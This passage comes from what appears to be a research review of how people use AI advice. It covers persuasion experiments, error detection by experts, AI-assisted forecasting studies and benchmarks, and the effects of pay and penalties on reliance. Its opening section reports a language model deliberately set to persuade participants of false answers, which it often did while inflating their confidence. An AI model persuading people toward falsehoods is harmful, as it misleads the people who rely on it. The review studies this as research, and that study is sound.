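Participants learned from the feedback, since they followed the two less accurate models less often by the fourth chat. The rates rose again in the fifth, probably because participants were less confident about that question. The researchers estimated from participants' stated confidence that about 40% would have switched by chance, so a model that had been wrong in all four earlier chats still persuaded people.

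The participants noticed the always-wrong model's errors. When they rated how often the adviser said things that were wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave the always-wrong model an average of 5.6 and the always-right one 3.0. But people can know that an adviser is often wrong without knowing which of its claims to reject. The participants also couldn't tell whether the always-wrong model was making mistakes or had instructions to mislead them, and rated both explanations about equally likely.

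The model's arguments did little to help participants notice when its answer was wrong. In the fifth chat, the model was about as persuasive when its answer was false (82%) as when it was true (76%). Across all groups, participants' accuracy on that question was 51% before the chat and 47% after, but their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%.

Feedback made a large difference in the later experiments. Jones and colleagues report that, with feedback, participants followed consistently right models 67% of the time and consistently wrong ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the right models 38% of the time and the wrong ones 48% of the time, so they did not learn which models to trust. The rates with feedback were lower than in the first experiment, perhaps because the last two experiments ended with a question that participants had answered confidently.

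In the first experiment, each additional 10 points of confidence in their first answer lowered participants' odds of switching to the model's answer by about 11%. Across the experiments, true arguments were more persuasive than false ones only when participants were already very confident. This suggests that people need to know something about a question before they can recognise a bad argument about it, although confidence is not the same as knowledge.

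In the fourth experiment, which gave feedback, participants followed the language model 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. A record of being right also increased participants' reliance on the model more than their reliance on human advisers. These results don't settle the objection raised by Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, because the human advisers were other participants who wrote their own messages. Participants may have followed the model more often because it argued better, not because it was an AI.

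The results may not apply to experts, who should do better than chance on questions in their own field. The model was also trying to persuade people of false answers, which an ordinary assistant usually doesn't do. But experts often lack the quick feedback that these participants had. A radiologist may learn only months later, or never, whether a suspicious finding was cancer.

### What makes an error detectable

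Experts notice an AI's error most easily when it is large compared with their own usual errors. The physician from earlier makes risk estimates with a typical error of 10 points. If an AI has a typical error of 6 points and its errors are unrelated to the physician's, their estimates typically differ by √(10² + 6²), or about 12 points. When the AI is wrong by 15 points on one patient, the difference will often look normal. For a physician with a typical error of 3 points, the usual difference is about 7, so a 15-point error is more likely to stand out. This may be partly why the very experienced radiologists caught more of the wrong suggestions, and why the West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than members of the public did.

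People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to evidence cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A physician can check a recommended drug dose against a reference book in a minute, but no reference book gives the share of tumour cells in a particular image. A pathologist could count the cells, but that would take much longer than estimating.

An expert who has already formed a judgment can compare it with the AI's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI's recommendation if they saw it first. The effect was particularly strong among physicians who saw a language model's explanation first. Fogliato and colleagues' results for veterinary radiologists are consistent with this, although the difference was small.

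More time should help too, but the evidence is mixed. The pathology staff in Rosbach and colleagues' study had no more negative consultations with the 10-second countdown than without it, but their estimates in those cases were further from the truth under the countdown. The researchers also cite one earlier study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced that reliance. Extra time is useful only if experts spend it checking, and the physicians who missed planted errors had an average of more than 12 minutes per vignette.

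Rare errors are harder to catch than common ones, even for an expert who reasons perfectly. Suppose an expert is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and the expert's errors are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is wrong 30% of the time, it will be wrong in 63% of their disagreements, so a disagreement is a good reason to doubt it. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, it will be wrong in just 8% of them. In 1,000 cases, an expert who always overruled the second AI would correct 16 of its errors and replace 196 of its right answers with wrong ones. To correct those 16 without introducing new errors, the expert needs evidence beyond the disagreement itself, such as a test result that the AI did not have.

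## Do AI advisers make human forecasters more accurate?

People with an AI adviser have often forecast somewhat better than people without one, but few experiments show whether they also did better than the AI alone. Forecasting is a good test of AI advice because forecasters, unlike many clinicians, eventually learn whether they were right, and because a language model can't have memorised the answer to a question about the future.

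### The Brier score

Researchers usually score probability forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates. If the bank cuts them, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and if it doesn't, (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25 (*AIA Forecaster*, 2025).

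Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is 70% and says so, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% or hedging to 50% would worsen it to 0.25.

Some researchers add up the squared differences for all possible outcomes. This doubles the score on yes-or-no questions, so it runs from 0 to 2. Logg and colleagues' study used this scale for national-security professionals.

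### Statistical forecasts of world events

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a contest to combine human judgment with machine forecasts (IARPA, *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*). *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) reports an eight-month trial in 2019 in which online workers forecast the answers to 398 questions on subjects such as elections, disease and petrol prices. Most of the machine forecasts came from simple statistical models that extended a series of past values.

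The researchers randomly assigned 547 people to see historical data, the same data with a model's forecast, or a version that also let them adjust the model. Charts and model forecasts were available for 177 of the questions. IARPA's evaluators ran a control group of 538 people on a separate platform with neither charts nor model forecasts. The table shows scores relative to the average for each question, and lower scores are better. A quarter of the scores in each group were better than the figure in the last column.

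| Group | Average | Median | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.02 | −0.26 | −0.49 |
| Historical data | 0.05 | −0.16 | −0.47 |
| Data and model forecast | 0.04 | −0.20 | −0.54 |
| Data and adjustable model | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.51 |

Seeing the model's forecast hardly changed the average score. Because the best scores improved, Benjamin and colleagues conclude that it helped skilled forecasters but not average ones. But scores also varied most in the group that saw a fixed model forecast. That group's average was no better than the control group's, so its larger share of very good forecasts must have been offset by worse ones. The model's forecasts may have helped people who knew how to use them, or they may just have made scores more variable.

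The researchers also combined everyone's forecasts into one. Their best method scored 0.3065 on the 0-to-2 scale and the best control method 0.3398, an improvement of about 10%. But their method used forecasts from both groups, so it had about twice as many forecasters as the control. Their better averaging formula alone accounted for about 31% of the advantage. Including the second group of forecasters added about 66%, and putting the statistical forecasts directly into the average added the remaining 3%.

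A fairer comparison is between people on the same platform who saw model forecasts and people who didn't. On questions covered by the strongest model, the combined forecasts of people who saw model forecasts were 6% more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. The models were more useful when few people had answered a question. In simulations that removed some of the human forecasts, accuracy fell less when the models' forecasts were included.

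### A good assistant and an overconfident one

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) let people discuss their forecasts with a language model instead of just seeing a number. In November 2023, the study's 991 online participants predicted what six quantities would be at the end of that year. All had to use a chatbot at least once but could ignore its advice.

Two groups used GPT-4-Turbo, which was a new OpenAI model at the time and had no internet access. For one group, the researchers told it to follow the methods of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. For the other, they told it to be overconfident and neglect base rates, which made it a "noisy" assistant. The control group used an older, weaker model instructed not to forecast.

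The answers to these six questions were quantities, not probabilities, so the researchers measured how far each answer was from the truth instead of using the Brier score. They removed extreme errors and put all the questions on a common scale. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good assistant and 0.64 with the noisy one. The assistants reduced errors by 24% and 28%, and the difference between them was not significant.

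The table shows the average error for each question. The last two columns show how far each assistant's own answer was from the truth when the researchers asked it directly.

| Question | Control | With good assistant | With noisy assistant | Good assistant alone | Noisy assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 | −6% | +13% |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 | +20% | +471% |
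| Bitcoin hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 | −49% | +57% |
| Commercial flights in operation | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −4% | +46% |
| AI preprints posted in December | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 | −55% | +322% |
| Roubles per US dollar | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 | −15% | +70% |

Which assistant comes out ahead depends on the question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power. Many participants seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price, which made their answers far too low. People with the noisy assistant made this mistake less often, and their median answer was about 100,000 times higher. Without this question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the noisy one by 29%, a significant difference. But Schoenegger and colleagues removed the question only after seeing the results, so this comparison needs another test.

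The noisy assistant's success does not show that bad advice is as useful as good advice. The researchers had told it to be overconfident, but participants gave a single number for each question, and the scoring did not penalise overconfidence. An assistant that is too sure of a roughly correct number can still help someone who has no idea of the answer, for example how many flights take off in a day. Participants gave no estimate before the chat, so their weight of advice (WOA) is unknown.

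Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that people benefited from discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model, even when its own forecasts were poor. The flight question fits this explanation, because people with the noisy assistant were very accurate although its own answer was 46% too high. But a chatbot can give different answers in different conversations, so participants may have received better numbers than the researchers did. Giving another group only the assistant's number, with no chat, would help show whether the discussion or the numbers made people more accurate.

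The experiment also had no group without AI, so the 24% and 28% are gains over people whose chatbot refused to forecast. That chatbot might itself have helped or distracted them. Unlike Benjamin and colleagues, the researchers found no sign that skilled forecasters gained more than others, but they measured skill with only a few short questions.

### People with AI compared with the AI alone

Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, also scored forecasts the AI made on its own. In this small pilot study, students and other adults in Berkeley, California, worked in teams of three but each gave their own forecasts. Twelve teams had no AI, and 14 could use one of four language models, which ranged from small open models to GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro.

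The questions came from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract's price serves as the market's estimate of the event's probability. Each team answered 10 of 30 questions. Ming afterwards sorted the people with AI into three styles by how they had worked. "Automators" took the model's answer with little further thought, "validators" used it to check a guess they had already made, and "cyborgs" reasoned back and forth with it.

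| Forecasters | Number | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People with AI, all styles | 42 | 0.136 |
| Automators | 24 | 0.104 |
| Validators | 9 | 0.317 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI alone | 4 models | 0.055 |
| Market | – | 0.035 |

The second row is the average of the three styles, weighted by the number of people in each. People with AI did slightly better than people without it, but worse than the AI alone, with a score more than twice as high. The validators would have done better by answering 50% to every question. Only the cyborgs scored better than the AI alone, and that difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Ming writes that the cyborgs matched or exceeded the market, but their score was slightly worse than the market's.

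These results can't show that the cyborgs' way of working made them more accurate. Ming did not assign the styles, and the cyborgs also scored higher on intellectual humility, curiosity and the ability to see other people's perspectives. Members of a team discussed the questions together, so nine cyborgs provide less evidence than nine people working separately would. The automators' score of 0.104 is also puzzling, because they should have scored about 0.055 if they had copied the models.

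The data also need checking. Ming excluded one participant with a negative Brier score, which is impossible because the score is an average of squares. People without AI had very similar scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.144 to 0.150 for their average, although luck should make scores on ten questions vary a good deal. Ming describes the findings as preliminary and plans a larger, preregistered study.

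The title's claim about model benchmarks goes further than the reported results. Cognitive ability, which Ming treats as the human equivalent of a benchmark score, did not predict accuracy among people with AI. This finding doesn't show whether people with a better model forecast more accurately than people with a worse one.

### Predicting which research findings will replicate

The forecasters in the studies discussed so far were mostly lay people. For *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) recruited 97 researchers, from PhD students to professors. In markets run in April 2023, the researchers traded on whether repeats of studies in their own fields would confirm the main findings. Some markets also included computer agents that had learned from 402 earlier replications. These agents were not language models.

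Each field had five studies. The table shows the average error, which is the distance between the market's final probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. A market that ended at 50% on every study would have an average error of 0.5.

| Field | People only | People and agents | Agents only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 0.378 | 0.523 | 0.528 |
| Economics | 0.414 | 0.411 | 0.452 |
| Sociology | 0.536 | 0.424 | 0.472 |
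| Political science | – | 0.386 | 0.480 |
| Education | – | 0.488 | 0.458 |
| Marketing | – | 0.490 | 0.430 |

Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that markets combining people and agents generally matched or outperformed markets with only people or only agents, but the figures support this only weakly. The mixed markets had a lower error than the agents alone in four fields, though the difference in psychology was tiny. In the three fields that also had people-only markets, the average error was 0.443 for people alone and 0.453 for people with agents.

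The agents' prices all ended between 0.61 and 0.76, so they predicted that every study would replicate. This was right for 17 of the 30 studies, while the mixed markets were right for 16. For one psychology study that failed to replicate, people alone put the chance of replication at 17% and the agents put it at 71%. The mixed market ended at 57%, so adding the agents turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. With only five studies per field, a few cases like this can decide which type of market looks best.

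### When everyone consults the same model

Organisations often average many people's forecasts because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If everyone moves toward the same AI estimate, its error enters every forecast, and averaging cannot remove it.

Suppose 25 forecasters each have a typical error of 10 points and an AI has a typical error of 6, with all errors unrelated. If every forecaster moves a share w of the way to the AI's estimate, the variance of the group average is

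(1 − w)² × 10²/25 + w² × 6²

The first part shrinks as the group grows, but the second doesn't.

| Weight on the AI | Each forecaster's typical error | Typical error of the group average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.4 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.74 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |

A weight of 0.74 on the AI's estimate is best for each forecaster but more than doubles the error of the group average, for which the best weight is 0.1. The example exaggerates this conflict, because real forecasters read the same news and already share many errors. Their unaided average would therefore be less accurate than in the example, which would justify a higher weight on the AI.

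Chakravorti and colleagues cite an experiment by Fügener and colleagues (2021) in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but the crowd less accurate. In the trial run for IARPA, however, combined forecasts were, if anything, slightly better when people had seen the models.

Schoenegger and colleagues tested the effect on groups by taking the median answer in each group. Without the Bitcoin question, the error of the median was 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the good assistant and 0.28 with the noisy one. The noisy assistant made individuals more accurate on average but nearly doubled the error of the group's median, probably because all its own answers were too high and pushed people's forecasts in the same direction. With the Bitcoin question included, the noisy assistant's group had the most accurate median, with an error of 0.41 compared with 0.55 for the control group. The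 researchers therefore draw no firm conclusion about whether such assistants help or harm groups.

An AI that makes different mistakes from people would be more useful to a group. Byun and Wilder found that GPT-5 models' errors were positively correlated with people's, and tried to change this by asking the models for contrarian reasoning. On the survey experiments, this made the correlation negative (−0.34). The AI's own mean squared error rose by about 23%, but the error of the combined human and AI forecast fell by about 4%. No other instruction they tried made the correlation negative, either on these experiments or on questions about future events.

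### How AI forecasters compare with the best humans

Whether a forecaster needs an AI's help depends on which of them forecasts better. The most prominent comparison is ForecastBench, a continuously updated test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to Epoch AI, the test takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases on subjects such as share prices or armed conflicts.

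In an earlier update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). It projected that AI would match the superforecasters in late 2026. The general public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd within a year.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably reached the superforecasters' level. It found no significant difference between superforecasters and the systems of Cassi AI (p = 0.41) or xAI (p = 0.15 and 0.16). The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good, and the institute says the evidence supports parity more than AI superiority.

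Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes even this. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so comparing them with newer AI systems depends on a statistical adjustment. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term questions and questions generated from databases. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but both points are about the design of the test. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

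ForecastBench also gives its forecasters the current price on market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared their scores as of August 2026 with the score they would have got by repeating that price. None of the 527 forecasters beat the price after a correction for multiple tests, and 442 did worse. The superforecasters' median and a Cassi system came closest to beating it. On these questions, a high score may therefore mainly show that a forecaster left the market price unchanged.

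When *AI forecasting in 2026* reviewed the evidence, professional forecasters still ranked above individual AI systems on another leaderboard, FutureEval. Professionals also outscored the AI systems in four quarterly comparisons from mid-2024 to mid-2025, significantly so in three. According to the review, earlier claims of parity based on questions with known answers are hard to trust, because information about the outcome can leak into such tests.

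The best AI systems are close to the best human forecasters on some questions, though it's unclear whether they have caught up overall. They are well ahead of most people, so an ordinary forecaster would often do better to copy a leading system's forecast than to adjust it. We don't know how superforecasters should use a current system's forecasts, because none of the experiments described here gave them such a system as an adviser. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey published in February 2026 in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat their benchmark by 2028.

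### What a less accurate forecaster can add

A less accurate forecaster can still improve a more accurate one's forecasts. Suppose a market's forecast is 70% on many questions. On half of them a model's forecast is 55%, and 67% of those events happen. On the other half its forecast is 85%, and 73% happen. The model exaggerates the difference between the two groups, so its expected Brier score is 0.224, worse than the market's 0.210. But it is right about which events are more likely, so moving the market's forecast a fifth of the way toward the model's, to 67% and 73%, lowers the market's score to 0.209.

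Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, measured this effect on 4,974 resolved questions. Most of the existing forecasts came from markets or crowds of people, and the rest from statistical models. After calibration, the best of four language models had a Brier score of 0.0946, 25% worse than the existing forecasts' 0.0757. Combining the existing forecasts with those of all four models still improved the score to 0.0732, about 3% better than the existing forecasts alone.

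The models helped most where few people had taken part. The combined weight on the models averaged 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the lowest participation, and 0.03 in the quarter with the highest. If the crowd's forecast is 70% and the models' is 55%, the combined forecast is 67% with the first weight and about 70% with the second. In a separate test on 1,173 later questions, the gain was similar in size but not statistically significant. The four models were openly available and could not search for information, so stronger systems might add more.

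The same reasoning applies when people help a stronger AI. They can contribute a forecast based on information the AI lacks, or they can improve the way it works. *Programming Prescience* (2026) describes people who have tried, with varying success, to build forecasting programs with the habits of good human forecasters, such as breaking a question into parts, looking for evidence against one's view and updating in small steps.

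A second forecast adds more if it is made independently, whichever forecaster is stronger. When Tiwari and colleagues showed the language models the existing forecast first, the possible gain from combining the two forecasts fell by about half. They did not test people, but a person who sees the AI's forecast first may likewise add less than they could have.

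## Do stakes, pay and accountability change how people use advice?

In most of the experiments so far, people lost little if they used advice badly. A physician who misses a cancer may harm a patient, may earn less if pay depends on results, and may have to explain the decision to colleagues. These pressures can have different effects, though people often call them all "high stakes". Serious consequences and payment for accuracy give people a reason to try harder to be right. Accountability, meaning that people expect to have to justify themselves to others, also gives them a reason to consider what others will accept.

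Most experiments on stakes vary the size of a prize, because experimenters cannot vary how many patients come to harm. Their results are better evidence of how money affects people's use of advice than of how responsibility for someone's life does.

### When more effort helps

Incentives can make people try harder, but extra effort improves the use of advice only if it helps them tell good advice from bad. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right on 80% of them. A person who rejects its advice gives the opposite answer, so final accuracy is

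0.8 × (share of right advice accepted) + 0.2 × (share of wrong advice rejected)

| Behaviour | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an incentive | 10% | 30% | 78% |
| More sceptical of all advice | 20% | 40% | 72% |
| Better at spotting errors | 10% | 50% | 82% |
| More trusting of all advice | 0% | 20% | 84% |

The sceptical person catches more of the AI's errors but becomes less accurate, because the AI is right four times as often as it is wrong. Scepticism improves accuracy here only if the share of wrong advice rejected rises by more than four percentage points for each one-point rise in the share of right advice rejected. Someone who can't tell right advice from wrong does best to accept all of it. An incentive that reduces automation bias can therefore make decisions worse, and one that increases reliance can improve them.

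### Payment for accuracy

Early experiments suggested that paying people for accuracy makes them rely less on good decision aids. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors Influencing the Use of a Decision Rule in a Probabilistic Task*, asked students to judge from other students' grades which of them had graduated with honours. The participants had a simple rule that was imperfect but likely to be more accurate than their unaided judgement. Those who could earn money for accuracy used the rule less than those who could not.

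This mistake is understandable, because a person can only do better than a rule that is right 70% of the time by finding the exceptions. But someone who overrides the rule at random in 30% of cases will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

*Pressure and Performance in Accounting Decision Settings* (Ashton, 1990) found a similar pattern among professional auditors who predicted companies' bond ratings. Money, feedback and having to justify their answers helped auditors who worked without a decision aid, but not those who had one. *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, an early abstract of a study by Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, suggests that incentives in these experiments encouraged people to put in unproductive effort instead of relying on the algorithm.

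*Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2024; published in *Management Science* in 2026) found the opposite. Its 1,489 participants, who were about 25 years old on average, estimated the nightly price of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna. Some received fixed pay, some were paid according to their own accuracy, and some competed in a tournament. After giving their own estimate, about two-thirds saw one from an algorithm trained on roughly 12,000 listings.

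When the researchers described the advice as coming from an AI alone, performance pay raised the weight of advice (WOA) by 0.14 on the first apartment and by about 0.09 on the later ones, compared with fixed pay. The tournament had no clear effect on the first apartment but raised WOA by 0.06 to 0.07 after that. When the researchers said the advice also drew on five human experts, people on fixed pay gave it somewhat more weight, but performance pay raised WOA by less.

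Relying more on the algorithm was the right response. When the researchers predicted the true prices from both estimates, the algorithm's estimate had a coefficient of about 0.85 and the participant's own first estimate had a coefficient of 0.05. The best weight on advice (WOA) was therefore about 0.94, and most people would have done well to copy the algorithm.

Even so, performance pay did not make people's final estimates significantly more accurate. The gain from having the algorithm at all was much larger than any gain from giving it slightly more weight, and people varied a good deal in both their first estimates and their use of the advice. When the researchers recalculated the final estimates as if everyone in a group had used that group's average WOA, performance pay did reduce the error. Performance pay therefore probably led to a small improvement that the experiment could not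 detect directly.

When advice was available, people on performance pay spent about six seconds longer on their first estimate of each apartment, but less than a second longer on their final one. Despite the extra time, their first estimates were no more accurate. They may have learned from the effort that the task was hard, which would be a good reason to trust the algorithm more, but the experiment did not test this.

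The results may differ from those of Arkes and colleagues because of the type of answer, since a person can follow a price estimate part of the way but not a yes-or-no rule. The older experiments also used simple rules, and people may now expect more from an algorithm. Paying people for accuracy does not have a consistent effect on reliance. The pooled studies of human advice also showed no clear effect of financial incentives on WOA.

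### Penalties and time limits

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested whether the threat of losing money works better than a reward. Their 302 crowdworkers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, the same kind of task that Schemmer and colleagues used. Each person judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules:

- 50 cents for each correct answer
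- 50 cents for each correct answer and a loss of 80 cents for each wrong one
- 50 cents for each correct answer given within 30 seconds

The AI was right on half of the reviews, and participants did not learn whether their answers were correct. Some participants also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or reasons written by ChatGPT.

With the penalty, people spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on the advice, but they did not use the advice better overall. Without explanations, they kept a correct answer against wrong advice 6% less often. With ChatGPT's explanations, they did so 8% less often, and they switched from a wrong answer to correct advice 5% less often. With highlighted words, they switched to correct advice more often and resisted wrong advice about as well as without the penalty.

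Trying harder could not have helped much on this task. In earlier research, people had identified genuine and fake reviews correctly only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, and reading a review for longer doesn't help someone who can't find useful clues in it. The experiment also compared a reward with a reward plus a penalty, so it did not test the effect of payment against no payment.

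The time limit did more harm. People had 30 seconds per review, roughly as long as they took without a limit, but used only about 20. With both kinds of explanation, they accepted less of the correct advice and more of the wrong advice, so they became worse at telling the two apart. Haduong and Smith conclude that hurried participants relied more on the AI, and some participants described doing so, but more reliance alone would have made people accept more of the correct advice too. The pathology staff, by contrast, gave the AI's estimates somewhat more weight under a countdown.

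The researchers' statistical model links pressure to lower accuracy. But it uses one coefficient for the penalty and the time limit together, so it can't show how much harm the penalty did by itself.

### Larger prizes

*Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, a doctoral thesis (Introzzi, 2025), reports two experiments in Milan that separated the effect of the size of the prize from that of the adviser's quality. The 44 people in the first experiment and 55 in the second judged the direction in which dots were moving on a screen. They gave a direction and their confidence in it, saw an artificial adviser's direction and confidence, and then answered again. Answers within 10 degrees of the true direction counted as correct. On some rounds, a correct final answer earned €20 and a wrong one cost €10. On the others, the amounts were €1 and 50 cents.

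One adviser was as accurate as the participant, and the other was correct on 20% more of the rounds. Participants knew how accurate both were. The thesis measures "influence", which is how far the participant moved from their first answer toward the advice, as a share of the angle between the two. This is equivalent to WOA.

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Influence, first experiment | 0.412 | 0.416 |
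| Influence, second experiment | 0.381 | 0.391 |
| Final accuracy, first experiment | 50.0% | 49.6% |
| Final accuracy, second experiment | 54.1% | 55.3% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. In the first experiment, people spent 4.3 seconds on their final answer when the stakes were high and 3.6 seconds when they were low, so they had noticed the stakes. The quality of the adviser mattered much more than the stakes did. In the first experiment, influence was 0.49 for the better adviser and 0.35 for the worse one. In the second, it was 0.43 and 0.34.

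Introzzi also calculated how much the advice should ideally have influenced the participant in each round, given everything the participant knew. With both experiments combined, high stakes brought people slightly closer to that ideal, from about 0.67 to 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is some evidence that high stakes improve people's use of advice, but the improvement was too small to make a visible difference to accuracy.

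The stakes were also lower than they looked, because participants received the average result of their high-stakes rounds, not the sum. In the second experiment, each person had 78 such rounds, so one more right answer added about 38 cents (€30/78) to their pay. Total pay could not exceed €25.

*Advice taking when the stakes are high* analyses a Norwegian television game show with far larger prizes. Its 49 contestants answered questions such as how many metres a cow walks in 24 hours, and could win up to 100,000 kroner (about $10,000). Three times in each game, they could ask for advice from friends or family, advice from celebrities, or the average answer from viewers in their home town. To win a round, they had to come closer to the correct answer than the average viewer nationwide.

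The contestants' average WOA was 0.58, well above the 0.39 typical of experiments with human advice. They ignored the advice in 12% of cases and adopted it completely in 22%. The size of the prize does not seem to explain the high average. In the final round, the money at stake ranged from 3,000 to 90,000 kroner, and its correlation with WOA was almost exactly zero. With 39 contestants, the true correlation could still be as strong as about 0.3 in either direction.

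This comparison also mixes the effect of prize size with the effect of earlier wins, because contestants built up the final prize by winning earlier rounds. There was some evidence that contestants gave advice less weight after winning rounds on their own. If a large prize made them more open to advice while the earlier wins made them more confident, the two effects could cancel out.

The high average may instead reflect the setting. Contestants chose when to ask for advice, faced unusual questions and, unlike laboratory participants, often had to accept or reject a friend's answer in front of a television audience. Stakes seem to have mattered more for whether they asked. None asked for advice in the first round, and 85% did in the last. Stakes weren't the only reason for this increase, because the last round was also the last chance to use a saved aid.

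The advice did little to improve accuracy. Contestants' final answers were off by an average of 22% of the range of possible answers. Ignoring all the advice or copying all of it would have produced the same average error, and averaging the advice with their own estimates would have reduced it only to 21%. In 117 of 147 cases, the contestant and adviser were both too high or both too low. Their errors therefore seldom cancelled out, which limited how much accuracy even a highly motivated contestant could gain from the advice.

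These studies provide little evidence about professionals who are responsible for other people. The closest is a tentative result from Fogliato and colleagues that the AI's red triangles influenced veterinary radiologists less on critical findings. On the present evidence, larger prizes make people slower but have little effect on how much they rely on advice or how accurate that reliance is.

### Paying people to answer without the AI

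A more direct approach is to pay people for being right without the AI's help. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from the observation that accepting an AI's answer takes almost no effort, while solving a problem does. A person who cares about both money and effort should accept the AI's answer if

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − cost of effort / (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one)

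Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and the effort of solving a problem feels as bad as losing 1 penny. The last term is then 1/6, or about 17 percentage points. Someone who would be right 80% of the time alone should accept any answer from the AI that has at least a 63% chance of being right. This is overreliance if only accuracy matters, but the person has not misjudged the AI. If the reward were 60 pence, the minimum would rise to 78%. Higher stakes should therefore reduce this kind of overreliance, but they should make no difference when the AI is more accurate than the person.

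To test the effect of a bonus, Holstein and colleagues asked 180 crowdworkers to identify objects in up to 30 distorted images within five minutes. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could accept the answer or identify the object themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus a 3 pence bonus if they had identified the object themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus a 6 pence bonus if they had identified the object themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

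| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer accepted outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI usually beats people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer outright. The general bonus was larger than it needed to be, since by the researchers' formula 1.25 pence would have been enough to offset the effort of solving an image. With an effort cost of 1 penny, someone who is right 80% of the time expects 3.8 pence from solving an image and at most 3 pence from accepting the AI's answer, so they should solve it themselves even if the AI is never wrong.

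Some people also got around the rule by choosing to solve the image and then entering the AI's answer, which they had just seen. The rate of "solved" answers that matched the AI's was 45% in the group with the general bonus, compared with 17% without a bonus and 32% with the targeted one. Some of these matches must have been honest, because people who solve more images will agree with the AI more often. But several participants said that they copied the AI's answers for the money. The drop in acceptance therefore overstates how much less they used the AI.

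The evidence that the targeted bonus improved accuracy is weaker than Holstein and colleagues suggest. They report a highly significant gain of one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a difference of that size would normally give a t-statistic of about 0.5, which is far from significant, but they report 5.0. The way they weighted participants in the analysis seems to have made the results look much more certain than they are. The gain was larger on images where people usually beat the AI, but by the same calculation it could also be due to chance.

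People who received the targeted bonus also found the task more demanding and completed fewer images. Multiplying average images completed by average accuracy gives about 15 correct images per person with the targeted bonus, 16 with none and 17 with the general bonus. The targeted-bonus group was slower but slightly more accurate, so it did better only if a wrong answer is worse than an unread case.

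### Having to justify a decision

Accountability can make people think harder or make them say what others want to hear. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a research review by Lerner and Tetlock (1999), sets out when each happens. People think more carefully and self-critically if they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about both accuracy and how people reach their decisions.

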